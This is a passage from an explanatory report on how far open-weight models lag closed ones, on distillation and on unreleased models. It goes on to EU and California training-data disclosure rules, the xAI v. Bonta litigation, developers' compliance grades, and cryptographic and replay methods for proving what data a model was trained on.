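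Much of the saving came from a mixture-of-experts design, which divides a model into parts and uses only a few of them for each token. R1 has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion for any one token. DeepSeek also stored numbers at lower precision and wrote its own code to move data between chips faster.

Marty and Warin accept that DeepSeek's R1 made the barrier to entry lower than people had thought, especially as DeepSeek released the model's weights and explained its methods. They give three reasons why it didn't remove the barrier. R1 was still behind the best closed models on some tests. Richer companies could adopt the same methods and apply them to many more chips. And cheaper AI leads people to use more of it, which sends more money to the cloud companies.

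The $6 million figure comes from DeepSeek's report on V3, the model from which it built R1, and covers V3's final training run but not the experiments before it. If DeepSeek spent the same share of its research computing budget on final runs as MiniMax or Z.ai, the full budget would have been about $25 million to $45 million, still less than 1% of OpenAI's $5 billion.

### How far behind open-weight models are

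Open-weight models let others start from finished weights without paying for the original training. How much this spreads power depends on how good the released models are.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. It takes each open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

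A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. The lag on the day of release allows a fairer comparison over time. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek's R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. These figures don't show a steady narrowing, and Epoch AI's don't either. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026.

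The result also depends on what one tests. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and that closed models had reached its level six to seven months before. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an earlier study by the UK's AI Security Institute, compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two organisations used different tests, so the later, slightly larger figure doesn't mean the gap widened again.

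Another comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 sets of test questions. Open models were four to six months behind closed ones where the questions were public, and eight to ten months behind where they were secret. One likely explanation is that developers train, on purpose or by accident, on material close to the public questions. If open-weight developers do this more than closed ones, the shorter estimates understate how far behind their models are.

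A lag of three to ten months, though short compared with most industries, matters in this one because customers pay a premium for the best model, and that income helps pay for the next. Owning chips is not enough to close the gap. Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of AI chips, yet its Ergo model is further behind than Kimi.

### Distillation

Other developers catch up partly by using the leading models. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. The weaker model learns to produce similar answers without receiving the stronger one's weights, and the developer can reuse the examples as often as it likes.

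This case comes from *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. Distillation is common everywhere and is not in itself illegal, though it can breach the leading developers' terms. It can't pass on all of the stronger model's abilities, and a developer that uses it still needs chips.

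In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued a joint warning titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called this distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy and said it had cut development time and cost. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring the distilled data.

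The agencies' timeline conflicts with the release dates of two models. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after DeepSeek had released the original R1. Outputs from these two models may have gone into later versions, but they can't explain how good the first R1 was. Older models on the list, such as GPT-4o, might have contributed to it.

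American officials had already raised the general charge with Chinese officials in July, at a meeting in Chengdu. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no commitments. This account comes from an American official. China's internet regulator did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

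People disagree most about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people who know how Chinese developers work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an article on why Z.ai's model does so well for its size, gives as the simplest explanation that the company is very good at its work and has been at it longer than almost anyone.

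The published evidence shows that distillation happened on a large scale, but not that it was the main cause. Showing that would require an estimate of how much worse the Chinese models would have been without it, which the agencies don't provide. Billions of tokens are a small amount next to the trillions in a pretraining run, but a small set of excellent answers late in training can change a model a great deal, which is why the Shanghai researchers considered 10,750 examples worth using. Tests can sometimes detect that one model learned from another, but they don't measure how much it benefited.

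### Unreleased models

All these comparisons use models that the public can try. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and there is good reason to think at least two companies did. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many of their employees doubt the strongest can be released safely. The gap between the best weights in existence and the best that anyone can download is therefore larger than 93 days, by an amount outsiders can't measure.

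If developers keep their strongest models for internal use, rivals will also find it harder to catch up. They can't collect answers from a model they can't query, and they may not even learn that some approach works.

### Whether the concentration will last

The leading developers' share of the world's computing power is likely to grow for a while. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 15–20% of it at the end of 2025, and OpenAI's supply was quadrupling each year while the world's tripled. As an illustration rather than a forecast, Epoch AI calculates that two companies that started at 20% and kept up that pace would have about 80% within five years. Annual spending on AI chips and data centres is already close to $1 trillion, and sustaining that growth would require far more.

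Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull clearly ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, which developers mostly don't receive when others run their released weights. The article treats the long-run gap as more a question of economics than ability, because open-weight developers need enough revenue to pay for the next model. If Moonshot or Alibaba decided that releasing weights was no longer profitable and stopped, the lag would grow every day, with no new release to shorten it.

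The most likely outcome over the next few years is that a handful of companies, nearly all in the United States and China, will hold the best weights at any given time, while anyone will be able to get weights about as good as the previous year's best public models. The leading companies may change, as they did when DeepSeek and Moonshot arrived. This forecast warrants moderate confidence because it assumes that open releases continue and that developers don't keep their best models private for long.

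Even then, the records will spread much less than the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, and none included the account of its training data called for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source.

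## What the law makes developers disclose about training data

The European Union and California each require AI developers to publish a summary of their training data, wherever they are based. Neither requires them to publish the data itself or list individual works. Authors and artists may therefore be unable to find out whether a developer used their work, even if it complies with both laws.

### The EU training-content summary

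Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market to publish a summary of its training content. General-purpose models, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. The provider must use the official form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The Act's preamble calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" rather than "technically detailed", and the Commission concluded from this that it could not demand a list of works.

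The summary covers data from every stage of training, including post-training, whether or not anyone holds rights in it. It excludes material that a model retrieves while answering a question, unless the developer also trains the model on it.

In the first part of the form, the provider identifies itself and the model, names any earlier model it modified, and gives the date of the newest data and the languages covered. It then chooses a size range for each type of material or gives an approximate size in another unit.

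| Material | Lowest range | Middle range | Highest range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million |
| Video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million |

These ranges are too wide to be very informative. The middle range for text spans a factor of 10,000, so the 5.9 trillion tokens Ai2 used to pretrain Olmo 3 would be in the same range as a collection of 2 billion tokens. Providers add all their sources together before choosing a range, and they don't have to disclose how much came from each.

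The second part of the form covers data sources and requires the most detail about public datasets. Providers must name and link to every "large" one, meaning more than 3% of all the public datasets they used for that type of material. They only have to describe smaller ones in general terms. For example, a provider that used 10 trillion tokens of text from public datasets would not have to name a dataset of 250 billion tokens.

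If the provider crawled the web or had someone else do it, it must name the crawlers, describe how they behave and what kinds of site they visited, and give the period of collection. It must also list the top 10% of domain names, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. For a crawl of a million domains, a large company would list 100,000 and a small one 1,000.

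The 10% is a share of domains, not of content, so if a few big sites supplied most of the material, the list could cover most of it and still omit nine out of ten sites. The Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped a domain that isn't on the list, but this is voluntary.

The Commission lets providers put the list of domains in a separate file or explain how to obtain it. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra names no domains, so unless OpenAI has done either, the summary lacks a list that the form requires.

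Providers disclose much less about licensed data. They state whether they have commercial licences from rightsholders and which types of material the licences cover, but they don't have to name the sellers. The European Commission's justification is that the rightsholders are parties to the contracts. That is a good reason for News Corp, which knows what it sold to OpenAI, but a weaker one for the people who made the material. A publisher or picture agency may license the work of thousands of contributors, who may not know which developers bought it.

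When providers obtained private datasets in other ways, such as through data brokers, they name those already publicly known and describe the rest. They also state whether they trained on users' conversations or on data from their other services. If they used synthetic data, they name the general-purpose models that generated it and describe any models that aren't on the market. A final category covers everything else, including scanned books and the work of paid annotators.

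In the last part of the form, providers explain how they respected site owners' opt-outs from data mining and what they did to remove illegal material.

The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models. Providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 and may leave gaps if they explain why the information is unavailable or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve. The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission, has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026 and can seek fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It will not check whether a provider used a particular work.

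Developers of open-weight models must publish this summary too, although the Act frees open-source developers from some other duties. A company that modifies someone else's model heavily enough to become the provider of a new one reports only the data it added and names the original model. Readers who want the whole history therefore also need a good summary from the original developer.

### California's AB 2013

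California's Generative Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency Act, usually known as AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems offered to Californians, free or paid, if the developer released or substantially modified them since the start of 2022. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, goes through the twelve topics that developers must address on their websites:

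1. The sources or owners of the datasets
2. How the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. How many data points they contain
4. What types of data they contain
5. Whether they include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
6. Whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. Whether they include personal information
8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information, which describes groups and not individuals
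9. Whether the developer cleaned or processed the data, and why
10. The period of collection, and whether it is continuing
11. When the developer first used the datasets
12. Whether the developer used synthetic data

The law calls for a "high-level summary" of these topics but doesn't specify how detailed it must be, and there is no official form. The law exempts systems whose only purpose is security or aircraft operation, and defence systems available only to the federal government. It does not exempt small companies or open-weight developers.

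AB 2013 also has no penalties of its own. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, expects the state's attorney general to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unlawful business practices. The state's Justice Department has requested money for this enforcement. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, put the maximum penalty under that statute at $2,500 per violation. The total would depend on how a court counted violations. If it counted one per model, a developer that ignored the law for ten models would owe at most $25,000.

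Private citizens can sue under the same statute, though few are likely to. Shen and colleagues explain that a claimant must have lost money because the developer failed to disclose something, which is harder to show than a loss from the training itself. A claimant who wins can get restitution or an order to comply, but not the civil penalty. A copyright owner would usually do better to sue for infringement.

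| | EU summary | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| Older models | Summary due by 2 August 2027 | Included if released since January 2022 |
| Format | Official form | Developer's choice |
| Amount of data | Broad range for each type | Number of data points, with ranges allowed |
| Public datasets | Names and links for large ones | Sources or owners, in unspecified detail |
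| Scraped websites | Top 10% of domains | Sources or owners, in unspecified detail |
| Licensed data | Yes or no, and type of material | Yes or no |
| Copyright | Steps taken to respect opt-outs | Whether protected material is present |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models that made it | Yes or no |
| Open-weight models | Included | Included |
| Highest penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | Probably $2,500 per violation |

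### One illustrator, one drawing

Suppose an illustrator posted a drawing on her own website and on a large art-sharing platform in 2021, and now wants to know whether a developer trained a model on it.

The platform is probably big enough to be among the top 10% of domains listed in the EU summary, so she can learn that the developer took material from it, but not whether her drawing was included. Her own site is probably too small to be listed. If the developer names a large public image dataset, she can follow the link and search for the drawing there. A match would be the best evidence available to her, although the developer might have filtered the drawing out before training. If the platform licensed its users' pictures to the developer, she would learn only that the developer has a licence for some images.

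She would learn less from a California disclosure. She might see that the developer used public internet data, that some of it was under copyright, and which years it was collected. If collection ended before she posted her drawing, she could rule out its use, but the dates can't confirm that the developer used it.

Even the dates in these disclosures can be hard to interpret. OpenAI's California disclosure covers its systems as a group and, according to Popular AI, dates the start of data collection to around 2018. Its EU summary for Astra gives March 2013 for the crawled data, and the illustrator cannot tell why the dates differ.

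### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

xAI, the developer of Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, three days before AB 2013 took effect. The company has since become SpaceXAI, though the case is still called *xAI v. Bonta*. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sue and posted disclosures instead.

xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) makes three constitutional arguments. The most concrete is about trade secrets. Developers spend a lot to find good data, particularly from sources their competitors aren't using, so a description of those sources could help a competitor copy the model or improve its own. xAI contends that consumers gain little in return, since they care how well a model performs and not which datasets went into it. The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and xAI argues that forcing a company to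 publish a secret takes it.

Sokhansanj, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, finds this argument plausible in principle. The Supreme Court has accepted that trade secrets can be property, and whether the state has taken one depends partly on whether its owner could reasonably expect to keep it confidential. AB 2013 applies to models released before the law existed, when companies had more reason to expect secrecy. SB 53, another California AI law, lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish.

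But xAI also has to show that the law requires it to publish something valuable. OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures are very general, and if the attorney general accepts them, xAI will struggle to explain why a similar document would ruin its business. California's lawyers point out that xAI has not identified a specific secret that it would have to reveal.

xAI's argument that the law is unconstitutionally vague partly answers this. It cannot tell how much detail California wants, it argues, so it must disclose too much to be safe. This is a fair complaint about the drafting. It also makes the trade-secret claim hard to assess, because a court that reads "high-level" generously to developers would remove most of the harm.

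xAI's argument with the widest consequences is that California is compelling it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. The outcome depends largely on how strictly the judges review the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which would require California to have a compelling reason for the law and to fit the law closely to that reason. California wants rational-basis review, which would require only a reasonable justification for making companies disclose factual, uncontroversial information about a product. Intermediate scrutiny falls between the two.

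xAI can cite a recent precedent. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked a state law that made social media companies report on their content moderation. According to Lawfare, the court held that those reports were not commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny. Training-data summaries seem easier to defend. A company that reports how it handles categories of speech chosen by the state has to take a position on contested subjects, whereas the origin of a dataset is closer to an ingredient on a label. California made a similar point on appeal when it called the disclosures "classic commercial speech", as quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

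Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to suspend the law while xAI's case continued. He treated the disclosures as probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as finding that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing", but an injunction requires a likelihood. He criticised xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

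xAI appealed. Its opening brief, which MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) summarises, attacks a weak point in the ruling. xAI argues that California had offered no interest except "consumer curiosity", that Bernal himself thought this insufficient, and that he refused the injunction on the speculation that the state might later prove something better. California replied that the summaries help people compare AI systems and judge where their biases might come from.

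Outside groups supported the state. In its brief, described in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight Institute argues for a relaxed standard of review where a law promotes accurate information about a product. According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), a group of AI researchers and policy organisations argued that nobody can properly assess a model without basic information about its data. One of their examples is benchmark contamination, in which a model scores well because it trained on the test questions.

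The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. This is probably the hardest question for California, because consumers might be curious about almost anything a company does. The court had not ruled by 28 November. AB 2013 remains in force, and the court is deciding only whether to suspend it for xAI while the main case continues.

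A broad ruling for xAI on free speech could endanger laws that have little to do with training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws at risk. A ruling based on trade secrets or vagueness would be narrower, and legislators could respond by allowing redactions or defining the required detail. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at a group that filed a brief for California, told Transformer that the courts would probably favour the state. He has an interest in saying so, but his prediction is reasonable because xAI has so far not named a specific secret.

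### How well developers have complied

For most of the first year, the leading developers did not publish the EU summary. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries to assess by March 2026, and none from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Some companies had published a paragraph or two about their data in other documents. The summary for Apertus received straight A's, and only Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed.

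The number has grown a great deal since. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a scoreboard run by the same researchers at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, listed 80 summaries by early December. They had graded 64 and were still assessing 16. The list now includes summaries from OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. In March, Blankvoort and colleagues had suspected that companies were taking advantage of the AI Office's lack of enforcement powers, and the later increase fits that explanation. But developers also released many new models in those months, so fines may not be the only reason for the increase.

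The researchers grade each summary from F to A+ for transparency and for usefulness. Judging by the names and the pattern of results, transparency seems to measure how openly the developer describes its data, and usefulness seems to measure whether a reader, such as a rightsholder, could act on the description.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
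| Kolibri-1 | Aleph Alpha | A+ | C+ |
| Firefly | Adobe | C+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Kolibri-1 shows how far apart the two grades can be. Every graded summary from OpenAI and Anthropic received a D+ for usefulness, which suggests that the companies chose a level of detail and reused it. The grades are the judgement of researchers who campaign for more disclosure, and a low grade doesn't establish that a summary is unlawful. Still, Astra's summary omits the list of domains, which would make it less useful to a rightsholder.

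AIAL also lists 46 models that appear to need a summary but for which the researchers found none. Google has 14, Anthropic 6 and OpenAI 4. The list is preliminary, and the researchers may have missed some summaries on hard-to-find pages, as they describe finding summaries as their biggest difficulty. A missing summary doesn't always indicate secrecy. Bria AI is on the list for FIBO 1.5, but it received a B+ and an A+ for its FIBO model.

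The two figures can't be added to give a compliance rate of 63% (80 of 126 models), because one summary can cover several models and several of the 80 summaries are for older Phi models. Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai appear on neither list, so the scoreboard provides no evidence about whether they comply.

The European summaries also matter to the American lawsuit. xAI has published summaries for Grok 4.5 and a Grok voice model, and they received grades of C or C+. The information in them is no longer secret, and California could reasonably ask why publishing a similarly detailed document would destroy xAI's property.

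### Whether disclosure achieves its aims

Shen and colleagues argue that laws like these rest on three fallacies: that the required information is enough to achieve the laws' aims, that companies will provide it accurately, and that publishing it will change what companies do.

How much information is enough depends on what a person wants to do with it. A general description is enough for someone who wants to avoid products trained on personal data. Someone who wants to know whether a model trained on their own name, face or book needs a way to submit that item and get a yes or no. An auditor checking whether the data represents the whole population needs a large random sample or the full collection. Neither the EU summary nor AB 2013 provides a lookup or a sample. The Commission's recommendation that providers answer questions about particular domains is the closest to a lookup, but it is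 voluntary and doesn't cover individual works.

Shen and colleagues make a similar criticism of Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on ten indicators about data, among others. The index makes companies easy to compare, but it is unclear what a better score on each indicator would accomplish for privacy or copyright.

A list of contents also doesn't explain the developer's choices. Two companies could name the same datasets but train on very different material because they filtered the datasets differently or used them in different proportions. The EU form doesn't require developers to report the mix of sources, and its section on removing illegal content excludes the choices they make to improve a model's abilities. AB 2013 is better on paper because it requires developers to explain why they processed the data and how each dataset serves the system's purpose,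 though a sufficiently general explanation would reveal very little.

Ensuring that disclosures are accurate is harder. Shen and colleagues compare them to American nutrition labels, which people often cite as a template for AI. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration took random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. AI disclosures are also much harder to check than food labels, because a laboratory can measure the vitamins in juice, but nobody can reconstruct a training collection from a model's weights.

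Even a court can find it hard to tell whether a list of training data is complete. In a California copyright case, Meta identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material. The judge said it seemed "rather fanciful" that there were no others, according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. Meta's list may have been correct. The plaintiffs could see that it was suspiciously short, but they couldn't tell from that alone which issues, if any, were missing.

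Developers also have a reason to be vague. A detailed summary can show copyright owners whom to sue, and American courts can award damages of up to $150,000 for one wilfully infringed work, sixty times the probable penalty for a violation of AB 2013. A developer with legally doubtful data would often lose less money by breaking the disclosure law. The EU's fines change this calculation for large companies, provided the AI Office is willing to impose something near the maximum. That maximum is three per cent of turnover, or €600 million for a company with annual revenue of €20 billion.

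Training summaries could change companies' behaviour even though few members of the public will read them and those who do may not understand them. Specialists such as journalists, trade unions and copyright lawyers can read them for everyone else, as the Dublin researchers already do. What these specialists can achieve depends on other laws. If American courts decide that training on copyrighted work is fair use, an author who learns that a developer used her book may have no claim. This knowledge is more useful in the EU, where a rightsholder who opted out of data mining can check whether the developer respected that choice.

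Blankvoort and colleagues have a good reply to companies that call disclosure too burdensome. If small teams of researchers and open-source developers can write good summaries, well-funded laboratories can too. The later grades support this argument. The Swiss AI Initiative, Pleias and OpenLLM France, which have far smaller budgets than Google, each received an A+ for usefulness on at least one summary.

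However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to the large companies. A developer that trains mainly on public datasets can name them all without revealing anything valuable, and the EU form requires the most detail about that kind of data. A company with licensed archives, private datasets and users' conversations can fill in every field honestly and still produce a less useful document. It also has more to lose by volunteering extra detail. Adobe's B+ for usefulness suggests that a commercial developer can do considerably better than OpenAI or Anthropic has. But Shen and colleagues object that even a complete summary is too general for many of its purposes, and that objection still applies to the good summaries from small teams.

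Making the Commission's voluntary lookup compulsory would be a modest improvement. A developer that keeps its crawl logs could answer a question about one domain with a simple search, without publishing its whole list of sources. This would take much less work than the work-by-work documentation that AB 412 proposed in California. The lookup would help the illustrator if the developer had crawled her website, but not if it had found the drawing only on the platform or in someone else's dataset. She would also have to trust the answer, because checking it requires access to the training data or some proof of what the data contained.

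## How provenance can be recorded and proved during training

A developer can let others check its answer to the illustrator by producing evidence while it trains the model. The easiest evidence to produce is a signed list of files, which is only as reliable as whoever signs it. The strongest is a mathematical proof of every training step, which removes the need to trust the developer but is so far practical only for small models. All these methods need the developer's cooperation, unlike the statistical tests that outsiders can run on a finished model.

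### Signed records

A software bill of materials lists a program's components, so that a company can quickly check whether it uses one with a security flaw. An AI bill of materials lists a model's datasets, any earlier model the developer started from, the training settings, the software environment and the files that training produced. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software bills of materials, now have fields for AI.

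Each file's entry can include a hash, a short code that a program calculates from the file's contents. The usual function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 32 bytes. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody has publicly shown a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. The developer signs the finished list with a private digital key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the list and whether it has changed since.

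In-toto, an open framework for securing software supply chains, extends this to a series of steps. A project's owner writes a layout that lists the steps and who may sign each one. Each step produces a signed file, called a link, containing the hashes of its inputs and outputs. If the dataset produced by the filtering step has a different hash from the one used in the training step, somebody changed or swapped the data in between.

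A signature shows who made a statement but doesn't prove that it is true, so a developer can leave a dataset off the list and sign the incomplete version. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a prototype training service that writes the record itself. Customers upload a dataset, a model and settings, but can't run their own code on the machines. The service trains the model, hashes all the files, creates the in-toto link and signs the bill of materials. Anyone who later receives one of the files can check it against the record.

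Creating the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether training lasted 13 or 231 seconds. These were tiny jobs, and hashing takes longer for larger files. At a gigabyte a second, one machine would need nearly seven hours to hash the 24 terabytes of Olmo 3's pretraining mix, which is negligible next to a training run that lasts weeks.

Someone who stole the service's signing key could forge records, and a customer who managed to run code on the machines could alter the training unobserved. The bigger obstacle is that the service offers only preset jobs, such as sorting images into categories. A frontier developer writes its own training code and is unlikely to hand its data to a locked-down service. It would probably run the record-keeping software itself, and so would again be signing its own statements. The cloud company that owns the chips could sign instead, but it may also be the developer's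 competitor, as Google is Anthropic's.

### Committing to a list of data

A developer can commit to the contents of its dataset without revealing them by publishing a hash of the full list of documents, which is a simple cryptographic commitment. If it later shows the list to a court, the court can hash the list and compare the result with the published hash. But checking a single document this way would require the entire list, so developers would normally use a Merkle tree instead.

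A developer has a list of four documents, A, B, C and D, and hashes each one. It joins the hashes of A and B and hashes the result, does the same for C and D, and then joins and hashes those two results. It publishes only the final hash, called the root. To show that A is on the list, the developer supplies the hash of B and the joint hash of C and D. The checker hashes A, joins that hash with the hash of B and hashes the result, then joins this with the joint hash of C and D and hashes again. The checker then compares the final hash with the published root.

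Each doubling of the list adds only one hash to this proof. A billion is about 2^30, so proving that one document is on a list of a billion takes about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes each. The developer should mix a secret random number into each document's hash. Otherwise a rival who guessed that B was a particular web page could hash that page and compare the result with the hash in A's proof.

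To prove that a document is absent, the developer needs a sorted tree, in which the documents' hashes are arranged in numerical order. (The random numbers would scramble this order, so a sorted tree needs another way to hide its contents, such as a secret key that the checker can rely on.) If the illustrator's drawing isn't on the list, two neighbouring hashes will have a gap between them where its hash should be. The developer proves that both hashes are on the list and next to each other, which takes at most about 60 hashes. Somebody has to check that the whole list is in order, because a dishonest developer could put her drawing's hash in the wrong place and then show her the gap.

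These proofs work only for exact copies. If the developer trained on a resized version of the drawing, it could truthfully prove that the original file was absent. For text, the developer can reduce the problem by removing spacing and formatting before hashing, but a paraphrase will still have a different hash.

A more serious limit is that the root fixes a list but does not prove what the developer trained on. The developer could commit to one list and train on another, or train on everything in the list plus a million pirated books. A commitment does prevent later revision of the list. In the California case where Meta named only nine magazine issues, an earlier commitment would have let the judge check that Meta had not shortened its list for the lawsuit, but not that the original list was complete.

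### Re-running parts of the training

Connecting the list to the weights requires evidence from the training run. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a protocol for this, which they call proof of training data. The developer gives an auditor its data, code and settings, along with the checkpoints of the weights that it saves anyway. The auditor could repeat the whole run, but a government that did this for every developer would need as much computing power as all of them combined. The protocol relies on four cheaper checks:

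1. The developer uses a hash of the dataset to set the initial weights and the order of the documents. Changing one document changes the entire order, so the developer can't finish training and then search for an innocent dataset that would have led to the same weights.
2. The auditor measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints. An unusually large jump suggests training that the developer hasn't reported.
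3. The auditor tests for short-term memorisation. Models do slightly better on text they have just trained on, and the effect fades. For each checkpoint, the auditor samples documents that the developer says it had just used and compares the model's error on them with its error on documents kept out of training.
4. The auditor re-runs a few segments, from one checkpoint to the next, and compares the resulting weights with the developer's. They won't match exactly, because different chips add numbers in different orders and round them differently.

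Choi and colleagues tested the protocol mainly on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. They simulated a developer who joins two separate runs to hide what went into the second, and one who invents checkpoints by averaging real ones. The memorisation test detected both, and needed only 1% of the data to detect the invented checkpoints. It could also flag segments where the developer had skipped some of the claimed data. The memorisation effect also appeared in other models with up to a billion weights, and was clearer in larger models. The new checks required about 1.3% of the original training computation, not counting the re-run segments.

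The protocol is much weaker against secret additions. An auditor can't test whether a model memorised a document that the auditor doesn't know about. Re-running a segment reveals the extra training only if the auditor picks that segment. Choi and colleagues therefore state that their method can't yet detect copyright violations. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its own attempts, is now an important part of how developers train models. The method doesn't apply to it because the data from those attempts doesn't exist when training starts.

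Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, give the chance of picking a faked segment as at least 1 − (1 − s)^k, where s is the share of segments that the developer faked and k is the number the auditor re-runs. With 30 re-runs, the chance is about 96% if the developer faked 10% of the segments, but about 3% if it faked one in a thousand.

The formula assumes that the developer commits to its checkpoints before it learns which ones the auditor will choose. In SciCheck, the developer does this with a Merkle root for each pass through the data. SciCheck also compares statistics from the developer's run with those from a run by the auditor, but fabricated runs that copied genuine statistics passed every such test and were caught only by re-running. The largest network in these experiments had about 500,000 weights, and the full procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as training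 it again. Most of that was the auditor's own run, which would be too expensive for a frontier model. The re-running alone took less than 1.5 seconds per submission.

Checking during training makes additions harder to hide. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that records every update to the weights in a signed chain, along with a hash of the data and a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after. The fingerprint after one update has to match the one before the next, so a developer can't insert an unrecorded update between them. The software also repeats about 1% of updates to check that the recorded data produced the new weights. In tests, it caught nearly all additions, removals and substitutions large enough to poison a model. On a model with 2 billion weights, it added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use.

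This is probably the most promising of the replay methods, though it can easily miss small additions. If a developer hid one book in a single update, the software would have about a 1% chance of repeating that update. In the fast version, a program on the developer's own machines writes the record, and Liu and Sharma make the strong assumption that the developer can't forge its behaviour. They disguise the program's code to make this difficult, but the developer controls the computer and can study the program for as long as it likes.

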